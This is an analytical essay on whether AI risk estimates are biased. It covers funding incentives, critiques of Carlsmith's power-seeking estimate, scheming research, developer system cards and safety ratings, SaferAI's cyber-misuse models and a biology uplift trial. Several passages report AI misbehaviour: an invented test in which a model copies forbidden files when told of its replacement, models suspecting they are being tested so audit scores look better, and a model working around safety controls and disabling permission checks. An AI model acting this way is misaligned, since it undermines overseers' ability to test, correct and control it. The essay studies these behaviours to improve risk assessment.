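Andreessen also wrote that some of the Baptists were bootleggers themselves, because a whole profession now earns its living from worrying about AI. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued more carefully that social and financial pressures were distorting forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. These forecasts affect estimates of danger. If a catastrophe by a given year requires advanced AI to exist by then, halving the chance that it will exist halves the estimated chance of catastrophe.

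Taylor began with secrecy. An organisation says human-level AI will probably arrive within 20 years, but that it can't give many of its reasons because publishing them would make AI arrive even sooner. Outsiders can't check this. She argued that funding also encourages predictions of short timelines, because a project that promises results soon attracts more money. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. By her account, it got €1.3 billion from the European Union, and observers widely considered it a failure by 2013.

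Her closest parallel was the Fifth Generation project, a 1980s Japanese government programme that promised thinking machines. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the Pentagon started a large programme of its own. Both the hopes and the fears were overblown. When the project fizzled out in 1992, the *New York Times* reported that some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get money from Washington. This is closer to evidence of motive than anything critics have produced about AI safety, though it is hearsay about unnamed people.

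Taylor also described how a field can discourage doubt without anyone planning to. When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised the dominant approach to AI, some researchers replied that he hadn't offered a better one. If critics must have a rival plan for building intelligent machines, people who think such machines are far off can't object, because they don't have one. Taylor thought most people were deceiving themselves rather than lying.

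Several readers replied that incentives could also push the other way. Many AI researchers in 2019 avoided predicting human-level AI soon because earlier booms had ended in ridicule and lost funding, which gave them an equally selfish reason to say it was far away. Others accepted that incentives mattered but thought she had blamed the wrong groups. Businesses gain from optimism, while universities, think tanks and charities gain when a technology looks both promising and dangerous, because people then come to them for advice. Events since then have weakened the sceptics' case. Six years later, one participant who had worried about a bubble bursting wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical importance, and that the enthusiasts, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction.

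The debate produced a sensible remedy for secrecy, which is for forecasters to publish a full probability distribution and say how much of it rests on undisclosed reasons and how much on ordinary evidence such as past trends. Outsiders still can't check the undisclosed reasons, but they can see how much the forecast depends on them.

### Thorstad's correction to an AI estimate

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has spent several years testing the estimates themselves in a series called "Exaggerating the risks". He started with climate change. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from superintelligent machines, and Thorstad treated the climate figure as too high. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022) makes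 the opposite criticism, that longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, don't take climate change seriously enough. One reader defended Ord by saying that he hadn't built a detailed climate scenario and had only adjusted a general starting estimate for human extinction. That makes the figure hard to refute, but it also leaves little behind it to check.

Thorstad's criticism of Joe Carlsmith's report, which multiplied six premises to reach 5%, is more specific. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on a claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an agent would be more likely to achieve its goals if it had power over humanity, which is nearly trivial and, he points out, holds for toddlers and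 toads. The second is that the agent would try to take that power, which depends on its chances of success, the consequences of failure and what else it wants. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that mathematical results on the subject have the same weakness.

This bears on Carlsmith's third premise, that it would be much harder to build AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do. Carlsmith gave it 40%. If part of his case supported only the trivial claim, the figure should be lower. Lowering it to 20% reduces the total from 5.1% to 2.6%, and lowering it to 4% reduces the total to 0.5%. Carlsmith later agreed that the argument requires a much more holistic look at how hard it is to control an AI's goals, capabilities and circumstances. He described the section of his report that attempted this as more a catalogue of challenges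 than a direct argument. Thorstad therefore found a real gap in the argument, but that doesn't determine how much the 40% should change.

Other people have put their own numbers on the premises. Carlsmith gives the results of a 2023 exercise with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
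|---|---|---|
| Building powerful, planning AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity loses control for good | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
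| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's estimates are lower than the superforecasters' in the first three rows, including the premise that Thorstad criticised. If safety researchers were simply alarmists, we would expect his to be higher in every row. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than he was about whether dangerous AI would be built, and much more optimistic about whether people could stop it. Their own estimates are also inconsistent. Multiplying their answers gives 0.2%, a fifth of the total they stated, perhaps because averaging each answer separately doesn't preserve the links between them. Anyone who accuses either side of exaggerating would have to say which of these figures is the honest estimate.

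Thorstad has also questioned whether a high estimate serves the people who raise money with it. Suppose that humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction in every century, forever. It can then expect to survive nine more centuries, since 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the figure to ten, a gain of one century. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000, the expectation rises from 999 centuries to 1,000, which is the same gain. Arguments that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value therefore depend on the danger being high now and then falling almost to nothing. Defenders reply that even with persistent risk, the benefit to people alive today may be large. That seems right, but it is a more ordinary argument for a grant, and a fundraiser who exaggerated the danger in every future century would undermine the argument from astronomical value.

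### Anecdotes about scheming

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field's methods has come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and hoped for a breakthrough. They collected striking anecdotes and read human meaning into signs that a chimpanzee may only have copied from its trainers.

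Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in scheming research, where researchers relied too much on anecdotes, described models in terms of human wishes and intentions, and often lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also pointed out that most of the papers came from a small, close-knit group of people who expect very powerful AI soon. These people are likely sincere, but sincere people can still see what they expect to see. The institute wanted better experiments and was not calling the risk trivial.

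An invented example shows why control conditions matter. Testers tell a model that engineers are about to replace it, and in 12 of 100 runs it copies files it was told to leave alone. A transcript from one of those runs would make an alarming news story about self-preservation. When the testers repeat the exercise without mentioning replacement, the model still copies the files in 11 of 100 runs. The model is bad at following instructions, which may be dangerous, but there is almost no evidence that it was trying to survive.

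This criticism deserves extra weight because the institute's staff had an incentive to praise the alarming studies. The institute's importance depends on governments believing that AI could be dangerous. Its staff still criticised the standards of evidence and left open how large the danger is, as one would expect of people who want to find out.

### Proposals for research norms

Other researchers want stricter rules for the opposite kind of claim, that a system is safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for safety research and a rubric for scoring papers against them. Navaie's main concern is false assurances of safety. He argues that researchers celebrate a 99.9% success rate in ordinary AI work but have to worry about the other 0.1% in safety work. He mentions that aviation engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure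 per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, because nobody has the accident records needed to calculate such a figure for advanced AI.

Navaie checked ten published papers on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. Nine discussed the limits of their findings in some depth. Four reported worst-case results, and only one met his standard for openness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie's method puts the upper limit on the share of alignment papers citing such a check at 27.8%, close to the 30% or so given by the rule of three. He concludes that independent checking can't be common in the field.

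The zero may partly reflect the way Navaie counted. A paper can't cite replications done after its publication, so even a field full of replications would score badly. Navaie also coded all ten papers himself, and he calls the results a pilot for a larger study with a second coder. The finding would be more persuasive if he had searched for later work that retested each paper.

His proposed code has a four-level "disclosure ladder", which would let researchers share evidence with a limited set of people when publication might be dangerous or would reveal trade secrets. This partly answers Taylor's complaint about secret reasons, because independent reviewers could examine the reasons even if the public could not, and the public would know that they had been reviewed.

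The code sets a stricter standard for claims that a system is safe than for claims that it is dangerous. Navaie wants "very conservative inference", and argues that researchers should scrutinise every safety claim as if it were false, because some failures would be irreversible. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether to release a system, but if it were used to estimate risk it would produce high estimates, much as EPA's cancer guidelines did. He also warns that a model may pass a safety test by deceiving the testers, in which case a pass, like a failure, might be evidence of danger.

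Passing a test is evidence that a model is deceptive only if deceptive models are more likely to pass than honest ones. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model would pass 95% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception to about 9.5%. If a deceptive model would pass 99% of the time, a pass raises it to about 10.4%. A pass may therefore be weak evidence of safety, or almost no evidence either way, but a researcher who counts it as a sign of danger has to explain why honest models would be less likely to pass.

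A code that required control groups for claims of danger and independent checks for claims of safety would guard against overstating either. Navaie's principle that important claims need outside verification could cover both, if journals and funders applied it as readily to frightening papers as to reassuring ones.

### Warnings that cost money

Some people have given up money or position to issue warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He denied leaving to criticise Google and said it had acted very responsibly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. In June that year, the *New York Times* reported that he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most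 of his wealth, as a result. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

These cases are good evidence that the people involved were sincere, and they count against the idea that raising the alarm always benefits the person who does it. They don't show that the warnings were accurate, because sincere people are often wrong. Nor do they show what the average researcher believes, since those who thought the danger small had no reason to resign over it.

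Private messages can show whether people believe what they say in public. In a May 2015 email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and said it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The worry was probably real, since OpenAI did not exist yet and had nothing to sell. But Altman was already using it as a reason to start a company, the pattern that both Taylor and the *Nature* editorial complained about.

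A company's motive to warn about AI can make its warning worthless as evidence, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is less likely than other evidence suggests, unless the company is for some reason more likely to warn when there is no danger. Suppose a person puts the chance of some AI disaster at 5% before hearing from a company. If the company would issue the warning whether or not the danger were real, the estimate should stay at 5%. If the company would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to about 7%. Sacks and Andreessen would need a separate argument to show that AI is safe.

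That argument would probably have to be about forecasts and mechanisms. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They differ on how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

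Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons that speakers gave on one podcast, and made no claim about the speakers' motives. A speaker with a financial motive might make the same causal arguments as one without. But a listener can check those arguments against evidence without knowing the speaker's motive.

Grants are often public, so funding records could in principle be used to test the accusation against safety researchers. But simply comparing their risk estimates with those of outsiders would mislead. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so researchers in the field would give higher estimates even if money influenced no one. Comparisons involving company employees have the same problem, since they may have joined because they were optimistic. A better test would follow individuals and check whether their estimates changed after a new job or grant,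 which requires estimates recorded before they had a stake.

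## Cautious and optimistic assumptions inside AI risk assessments

AI companies publish assessments of their own models, so critics can check the reasoning without guessing at motives. The main document is the system card, a report released with a new model that describes what the developer tested and which safeguards it added. Few system cards give a probability of disaster. The developer usually defines a level of dangerous ability in advance, tests whether the model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. Murray and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, object that this measures a source of risk rather than the risk itself, which also depends on who wants to attack, whom they target and how the harm would occur.

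### Ratings under doubt

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, with tighter security for the model's files and filters against requests for help with weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to require these measures, but it adopted them because it could not rule this out. It had been able to do so for every earlier model.

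OpenAI reasoned the same way in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological risk without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High for cyber-attacks as a precaution. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above High, and on 1 September it rated the model Critical.

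A rating of this kind is a conservative assumption but not an inflated estimate, as long as people report it as a precaution. Suppose a developer thinks each of ten models has a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold, and treats all ten as if they had. On average, only two will have crossed it. A campaigner who cites "ten models rated High" as ten dangerous models exaggerates fivefold, although the developer said nothing false. The precaution seems to have been justified for Astra, since a possibility became a rating in under four weeks, though the same company made both judgements.

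Developers don't always assume the worse case when evidence is unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes a test of how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score too near the top for it to tell them apart) and because the targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons to distrust the score, but a saturated test can also miss ability above its ceiling. Under the reasoning Anthropic used in May 2025, an inconclusive result would have justified assuming that the model had crossed the threshold.

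The difference may arise because a developer that already has the safeguards a threshold requires can treat the threshold as crossed and still release its product. Without adequate safeguards, the same caution could mean withholding the product. If so, precaution would be weakest at the highest thresholds, where a mistake would do the most harm. OpenAI's Critical rating is a counterexample, although the company began releasing Astra two days later with its strongest cyber functions restricted.

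### Safety margins

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. Developers who sign it decide in advance how much risk they would accept, and include a safety margin when they judge whether a model stays within that level. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what a model can do, and people getting around safeguards.

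The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so two companies could both comply with margins that differ tenfold. A developer that has already raised its estimate to allow for weak tests, and then adds a margin for weak tests, counts the same uncertainty twice. But the Code lists the uncertainties that the margin should cover, so a reviewer can ask which of them the developer has already included in its estimate.

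Anthropic has also put margins into its safeguards. Its classifiers, programs that scan requests and block dangerous ones, have a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than the company eventually wants, and Anthropic accepted that they would block some customers' harmless requests. A wider margin in a classifier can reduce the risk itself, unlike a margin in a risk estimate, which changes only what people believe about the risk.

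False alarms create pressure to narrow the safety margin. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work with both medical and weapons uses, such as virology and toxicology. Suppose the filters had been stopping 1,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous. If Anthropic could identify 850 harmless requests and let only those through, it lost no protection. If it loosened the filter equally for all requests, eight or nine of the ten dangerous ones would now get through. The continued bar on virology suggests that it did something closer to the first. Still, the evidence that prompts such changes is mostly about false alarms, because scientists complain when a filter blocks them, while people who wanted a harmful answer don't complain about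 getting it.

### What pushes ratings down

An assessment covers only the dangers on its list. The Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Murray and colleagues designed their method for these four and don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

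Tests can also miss some of what a model can do. Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out the most that an AI system can do in a test, by giving it better instructions, tools or more attempts. If one in 50 ways of prompting reveals a dangerous ability, testers who try ten will miss it 82% of the time, while a community of users who try 200 will find it 98% of the time. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review of a system card by thezvi, reports that Anthropic itself described one of its tests of the model as under-elicited. Tests can also overstate ability, for instance when a model has seen the answers in training, but a developer that looks for this error can often detect it, whereas an ability that nobody has found does not show up in the results.

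Developers also assess their own models. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. In another part of the Opus 4.6 review, thezvi describes Anthropic's decision process, in which one team tests the model, a second team criticises the findings, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives them, and the chief executive decides. The second team is a real check because its job is to find fault, but the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue.

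Competition leaves developers less time to check their models. Anthropic published system cards for new models on 28 May, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026. A developer that spends another month on elicitation loses a month to its rivals, while the benefit of finding a hidden ability goes mostly to the public. Every false alarm in its filters, however, hurts the company itself. Commercial pressure can therefore lower a risk estimate without anyone falsifying a result, by determining when testing stops and which kind of error the company corrects first.

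Companies can also change what follows from a rating. Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic called its November 2025 decision to keep Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 non-trivial, and expected in practice to treat later models as ASL-4 in their capacity to work autonomously. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months that would go beyond the system cards.

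Dropping the pledge weakened the response to danger, but its effect on the estimates is less obvious. When a high rating could force the company to stop, everyone whose work depended on the next model had a reason to prefer a low one. Without that consequence, staff may find it easier to give a high rating. Critics who want both honest ratings and strict consequences have to deal with this conflict, most directly by having someone outside the company make the rating.

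Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research since the previous report. A model that falls short of a threshold in September may therefore have been judged against a different threshold from one that fell short in the spring.

### The Claude Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, shows how these assumptions combine in one assessment. Anthropic concluded that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, that it had not doubled the pace of the company's research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) was low.

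#### Weapons

A model reaches Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. If this treatment is mistaken, it overstates the danger.

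Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 mainly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two scored similarly, and Opus 5.5 had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the other model. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had said three weeks before that it held "with some uncertainty". Its summary for Opus 5.5 left out that caveat, which makes the model look safer. A missing label can also overstate risk, as when an upper bound is repeated as a prediction.

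Treating a model's weaknesses as disqualifying also tends to lower its risk rating. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July release, thezvi noted that Anthropic had counted unproductive self-checking and a poor sense of a task's proper scope among the model's limitations, and argued that a skilled user could overcome such weaknesses. If so, the tests measured what the model does without good management, which a team capable of attempting a new weapon would presumably provide. Assessments can also overstate the risk, because a model that passed every test on a computer might still fail to replace someone who knows how to handle a culture in a laboratory.

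A risk assessment that compares only the abilities of models leaves out price. Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), so a fixed budget buys about 1.7 times as many attempts. Thezvi accepted rating Opus 5 by its similarity to an earlier model only if someone had confirmed that a lower price and higher speed did not change the answer. Price probably matters little for creating a new pathogen, where laboratory work is the bottleneck, but it matters much more for fraud, where an attacker can try again.

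Comparing each new model only with earlier ones can also miss a large cumulative increase in capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 based its overall conclusion on the finding that the model did not surpass the company's most capable one. If each of ten successive models is 7% better than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, yet the final model is almost twice as good as the one before the first of the ten. Testing every model against the threshold itself prevents this, as long as the tests haven't saturated.

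#### Research speed-up

Anthropic also watches for the point at which AI speeds up AI development. It found Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in this respect, but far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers. It saw no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

Each qualifier in that finding makes the threshold harder to reach. A burst of rapid progress doesn't count because it isn't sustained, and progress with another possible cause doesn't count because nobody can attribute it to AI. For example, a company might develop models 2.2 times as fast as before while also having more staff and chips. If it thinks those resources account for a 1.3-fold gain, AI's contribution is 2.2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.7, and the company is under the threshold. If it thinks they account for only a 1.05-fold gain, AI's contribution is 2.1 and the company is over.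 Outsiders can't easily check the company's estimate. Staff may also overrate how much a tool helps them, which would inflate an internal measure.

The formal tests are inconclusive. In July thezvi complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes". The general impressions of people who work with a model every day are still evidence, but those people are employees of the company being assessed.

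This is the conclusion that outsiders checked most directly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic reported that external findings were consistent with its own. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It took no payment, which removes one source of bias, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold and had not assessed the model's alignment. An outside check like this can catch a large error but would probably miss an ability that takes more than two weeks to draw out.

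#### Misalignment

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic carried over the "low" misalignment rating from its August risk report. That report deals mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", and covers others briefly, so the rating depends on how closely Opus 5.5 resembles models Anthropic had examined earlier.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on an assessment that the company's most capable public model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, and added that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. By 1 September Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. By its own later judgement, the earlier rating had been too confident, and the comparison with Fable 5 had extended that rating to Opus 5.

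The August report supports its rating with a series of claims, including that severe misalignment which runs through a model's behaviour and which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". This claim shows that reassurances can compound just as cautious assumptions can. Anthropic derives it from four weaker claims: experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each make such misalignment unlikely, while experiments with deliberately bad training and the actual training process each make it somewhat unlikely.

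Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a model has such a flaw, and each of the four pieces of evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound. If the four are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as the company's ability to recognise a misaligned model, they amount to a single piece of evidence, and the chance falls only to about 8%. The right figure is presumably between these two, but a verbal scale that runs from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely" makes it hard to tell where. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which might catch errors of reasoning but is a poor check on whether Claude can be trusted.

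Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that in nearly 2,000 simulated scenarios testing its alignment, Opus 5.5 tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic admitted that the model often seems to suspect it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use hard to predict from these results.

Suppose two models both break a rule in 1% of runs when they take the situation to be real and in 0.1% when they suspect a test. The older model suspects a test in 20% of scenarios, so it breaks the rule in 0.82% of them. The newer one suspects a test in 90% of scenarios, so it breaks the rule in 0.19%. The measured violation rate is 77% lower, although the two models would behave the same in real use. Nothing suggests that greater suspicion of tests explains the whole improvement in Opus 5.5, but the score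 alone can't rule it out.

Other features of the tests exaggerate how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic designs audit scenarios to tempt the model, including impossible tasks and situations modelled on past incidents, so the violation rate should be higher than in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls or launching helpers with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure includes only the cases the monitors detected, and Anthropic took its tests as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

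### SaferAI's nine cyber-attack models

SaferAI estimates harm in numbers, which system cards usually don't do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading cyber power, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each, they estimated the expected yearly damage if attackers had no useful AI, if they had the best AI of late 2025, and if they had AI able to complete every task in two hacking benchmarks. The increase over the first case is the uplift, the extra harm from using AI.

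The Cybench benchmark has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and the best systems that the researchers considered could do 55% of them. BountyBench has 40 vulnerabilities from real software, and the best systems could do 12.5% of that benchmark. The researchers' middle case went out of date quickly. According to thezvi, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's own cyber evaluations by February 2026.

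Murray and colleagues asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They fitted a probability curve to each answer, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead of stacking high values. In each run, they drew every factor from the curves of one randomly chosen expert.

Drawing every factor from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between errors. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. Combining one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of damage would lose that correlation and make extreme totals seem less likely than the experts' own views imply. The researchers also asked for the probability that each step of an attack succeeds if the previous one did, as critics of the multiple-stage method recommend.

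#### Human and simulated experts

The method needs thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. The nine who accepted covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and made 50 estimates each. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

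On the scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a far larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times larger.

Such a gap arises because low estimates compound too. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human estimates, their total is an eighth of the human total. If each estimate is 70% lower, their total is about 1/37 of the human total.

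No record of real attacks shows whether the human panel or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The human panel was small, and people who agree to spend weeks on a study of AI-assisted crime may be more worried than those who decline. One panelist gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. But the researchers think the simulated experts, who supplied the figures for eight of the nine scenarios, may systematically underestimate total risk.

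Two of the scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, came out less harmful with the AI of 2025 than with none. The simulated experts partly justified this by saying that clumsy tools would get in a skilled attacker's way, but the result also had a statistical cause. For quantities, the researchers used a probability distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose that without AI the number of attacking groups is most likely 2 but could be anywhere from 1 to 30, which gives a mean of (1 + 8 + 30) ÷ 6 = 6.5. If a simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely number is 3 and the range is 1 to 8, the mean is (1 + 12 + 8) ÷ 6 = 3.5. The most likely number has risen by half but the mean has nearly halved, because the expert's new range did not carry over the uncertainty in the original figure.

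#### Admitted omissions

Murray and colleagues list their simplifications at length and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The table sorts the main simplifications by their likely effect on the estimated harm with AI.

| Assumption or omission | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers have full use of the AI system, whatever its safeguards | Too high |
| Every attacker in the scenario uses AI | Too high |
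| Defenders don't respond with better defences or AI of their own | Too high |
| Researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help | Too high, if readers apply the result to all cybercrime |
| Entirely new kinds of attack are missing | Too low |
| Experts' ranges may not capture rare, extreme damage | Too low |
| Harm counts only in dollars, even where an attack could kill | Too low |
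| AI gives no help with steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time | Too low |

Some of these can be roughly quantified. Suppose a kind of attack does $10 million of damage a year without AI and would do $40 million if every attacker could make full use of it. If safeguards keep two-thirds of the attackers from getting that help, and all attackers do equal damage, the total is $20 million, and the uplift is $10 million rather than the model's estimate of $30 million. The researchers left out a factor for safeguards because people still regularly get around those on leading models, but they acknowledge that it will matter more as safeguards improve.

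Ignoring steps that usually succeed has a smaller effect. If an attack included four steps that each succeeded 85% of the time, and AI raised all four rates to 100%, the attack would be about 1.9 times as likely to succeed.

Some flaws can make one estimate too high and another too low. Attackers talk mostly about attacks that worked, so public data may overstate the baseline success rate. This would raise the estimate of total damage but lower that of uplift, because the success rate of an attack that already works half the time can at most double.

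### Opposite errors

Cautious and optimistic assumptions in the same assessment do not necessarily cancel out. Four entries in the table push each way, but the count does not show how large their effects are. If the cautious assumptions in an estimate overstate harm by a factor of between 2 and 50, and the omissions understate it by a factor in the same range, the estimate could be right, or it could be as much as 25 times too high or too low. The second error moves the middle of the range closer to the truth but makes the range wider.

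Errors can also cancel out in a total and still mislead. If a company faces two dangers, each with a true probability of 1%, and estimates one at 1.9% and the other at 0.1%, its total of 2% is correct, but it will spend nearly all its effort on the first. A similar error could occur if developers are cautious about known weapons, for which they have filters, and optimistic about misalignment, for which the tests are weaker. Extra filtering of biology questions would not reduce the risk from a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

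The errors also change in size over time. Assuming that attackers have full access to a model overstates harm more as safeguards improve, and alignment tests understate risk more as models get better at recognising them. Two errors that balanced in 2025 would therefore probably not balance a year later.

People also correct excess caution faster than omissions, because a cautious filter or rating annoys customers every day, while an omitted scenario draws no complaints until it happens. Finkel's worry about removing caution while leaving the gaps therefore applies more strongly to a company that bears the burden of its own caution.

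An assessor can do better by estimating the size of each error separately. A SaferAI model could include a factor, with its own range, for the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and a leak term for attacks nobody has modelled. The simulation would then show how much each one changes the total. Anthropic can't do the same with a rating of "low", because it isn't a number.

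## AI risk estimates compared with trials, forecasts and incidents

SaferAI's estimates came from experts, or from a language model imitating them, and nobody could check the estimates against real attacks. Other claims about AI risk are easier to check. Researchers have run a randomised trial of laboratory skills, compared forecasters' predictions with what happened, and documented cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

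A warning about AI usually contains a claim about capability (what a model can do) and a claim about harm (how much damage follows). People can overestimate one and underestimate the other. Suppose an expert says that models will need six years to match the best virologists, and that an epidemic will probably follow within a year. If models match the virologists in one year and no epidemic follows, the expert underestimated capability and overestimated harm. Sceptics and campaigners could then each correctly cite half of this result. Harm also depends on uplift (how much a model helps its user), because a model may give a correct answer that its user can't put into practice.

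### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a laboratory how much language models help novices. From June to August 2025, 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone and without instruction on tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a model.

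The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group had the advantage. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group.

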